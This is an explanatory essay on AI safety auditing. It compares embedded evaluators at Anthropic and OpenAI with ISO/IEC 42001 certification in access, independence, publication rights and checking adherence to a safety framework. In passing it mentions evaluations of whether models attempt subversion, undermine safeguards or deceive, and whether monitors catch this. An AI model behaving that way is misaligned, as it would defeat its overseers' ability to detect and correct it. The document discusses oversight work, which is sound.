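By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It must also announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

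All of this concerns process, and an outsider could verify nearly all of it from a contract, a staff list and the minutes of a meeting. The "internal standards" are company rules, which no recognised body has to approve, and nobody has announced a result that a model must achieve. The auditor may also start work a month before the minimum standards exist, and until then it would have little to audit against.

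The promises are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. This would still be an improvement for a developer that has never given an outsider access, but the value of the promise depends on what the contract allows the auditor to see and publish.

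### What the embedded evaluators examine

Anthropic and OpenAI have already arranged for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal models and records. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "employee-like access" so that they could verify the company's safety practices and commitments. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks.

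Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive this access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR sent six people. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

Their tasks are much closer to the gravest risks than a management audit is.

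| What outsiders examine | Who does it | Kind of finding |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a developer assigns duties, assesses risks and corrects mistakes | ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers | Process |
| Whether OpenAI's monitors catch misbehaviour | METR | Measured property |
| How a model misbehaved during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward | METR | Measured property, within the records it can search |
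| Whether demanding tests lead OpenAI's models to undermine their safeguards | Apollo Research | Measured property |
| Whether training encouraged them to do so | Apollo Research | Overall judgement |
| Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation well | Transluce | Overall judgement, based partly on measurements |
| Whether the use of AI to speed up research at Anthropic creates catastrophic risk | METR | Overall judgement |

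Some of these claims could become certifiable. If experts agreed on a list of 500 kinds of misbehaviour, a laboratory could state how many of them a named version of a monitor had caught. Other claims are too broad to certify. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research will assess the claim that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". If Apollo Research read 30,000 randomly chosen records and found no attempt, the rule of three would still allow one attempt in every 10,000 uses, even if it recognised every attempt it read. It could certify what it found in those records, but would need a further argument to support the claim about all internal use.

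Goodfire studies the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers train them better. That may well make the models safer, but a certifier is not allowed to give its client this kind of help.

### How this differs from a certification audit

The terms vary even within OpenAI's programme. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail about its conditions.

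| | ISO/IEC 42001 audit | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Documents, interviews and a sample of records within the agreed scope | "Employee-like" | A handful of models and selected tests for six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Independence | The certifier may not advise its client, and an accreditation body usually supervises it | Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially | OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work, and approves the staff |
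| Publication | The certificate's validity and scope; nearly everything else is confidential | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can redact but not veto them | Transluce writes the report, OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Is there a pass? | Yes | No | No |

Access has caused the most disagreement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can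 ask to speak to more people and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

Evaluators have started to write standards. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's document on minimum operating conditions. No recognised standards body has approved AEF-1, so it isn't a formal technical standard, but it is a good candidate for one. A committee could agree on what an evaluator must disclose about its access and funding long before anyone agrees on how to measure deception.

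Independence is harder to judge than access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR had disclosed those ties itself, and it once published *Clarifying METR's auditing role* to correct the impression that it had audited anything. The comparison with banks fails on independence, since a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. But certifiers also depend on their clients, who choose them and can hire others. Accreditation reduces that problem, and embedded evaluators don't seem to have an equivalent to it.

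The right to publish is the evaluators' main advantage, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so and to list important evidence that it couldn't discuss.

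Apollo Research has a similar right to explain how redactions limit its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so. Readers therefore learn where the gaps are, which they wouldn't from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more troubling, because the risk of harm before release is one of the main reasons to have embedded evaluators. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, so somebody with authority will see those results, but the public won't.

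### Certifying that a company keeps its word

A certifier could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, even without agreement on how dangerous the model is. Suppose the developer commits to test whether a new model can help with cyberattacks before any internal use, repeat the test every three months, and have a named executive make a written decision. An auditor could compare the test dates with the computing records, read the decisions, and ask employees what happened.

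This would be useful now because developers announce many commitments, and outsiders can seldom tell whether they keep them. Under SB 53, a developer can also be penalized for breaking its framework, so an independent auditor's evidence could help the state enforce the law. A company that expected an audit might also write its commitments more carefully, and its safety staff might have a stronger argument for keeping them when a release is running late.

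The objection to certifying that a company follows its own framework is that the company chooses the test. The maker of the CV-ranking software could set its minimum score at 0.55 and pass, and a developer of advanced models could set an equally lax standard where the dangers are much greater. If one company promises to stop training when a model reaches a stated score on a test of autonomous hacking, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures", the first might breach its framework by stopping two days late, while the second could hardly breach its framework at all. If certificates reported only adherence, the less careful company would have the better record, and its competitors would learn to make their own commitments vague.

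The agreements in OpenAI's programme could pass or fail an audit depending on which promise the auditor checks them against. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets the company's commitments under the Accord, but not Altman's promise of employee-level access.

OpenAI has also tried to shape the assessments. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before publication, which can be justified, for example when a finding would show attackers how to break in. An assessor who can look only where the company suggests will miss problems the company has overlooked. METR's agreement to set its own priorities within the chosen training run partly addresses this.

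Even a fairly specific framework can leave the auditor with a hard decision. Anthropic's framework includes an early warning threshold for automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A certifier would have had to decide whether this was a nonconformity. METR could instead publish its disagreement and uncertainty, which was more informative than either verdict.

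The objection is strong if a certificate shows only that a developer follows its own framework. It is weaker if the certificate must also reproduce the framework's thresholds and list every change that loosened them since the last audit. A regulator could also set minimum requirements for the framework, such as a test before internal use and a limit that the developer can't raise without giving public reasons. Certifiers could then check whether the developer follows its framework, while embedded evaluators examine whether the limits make sense.
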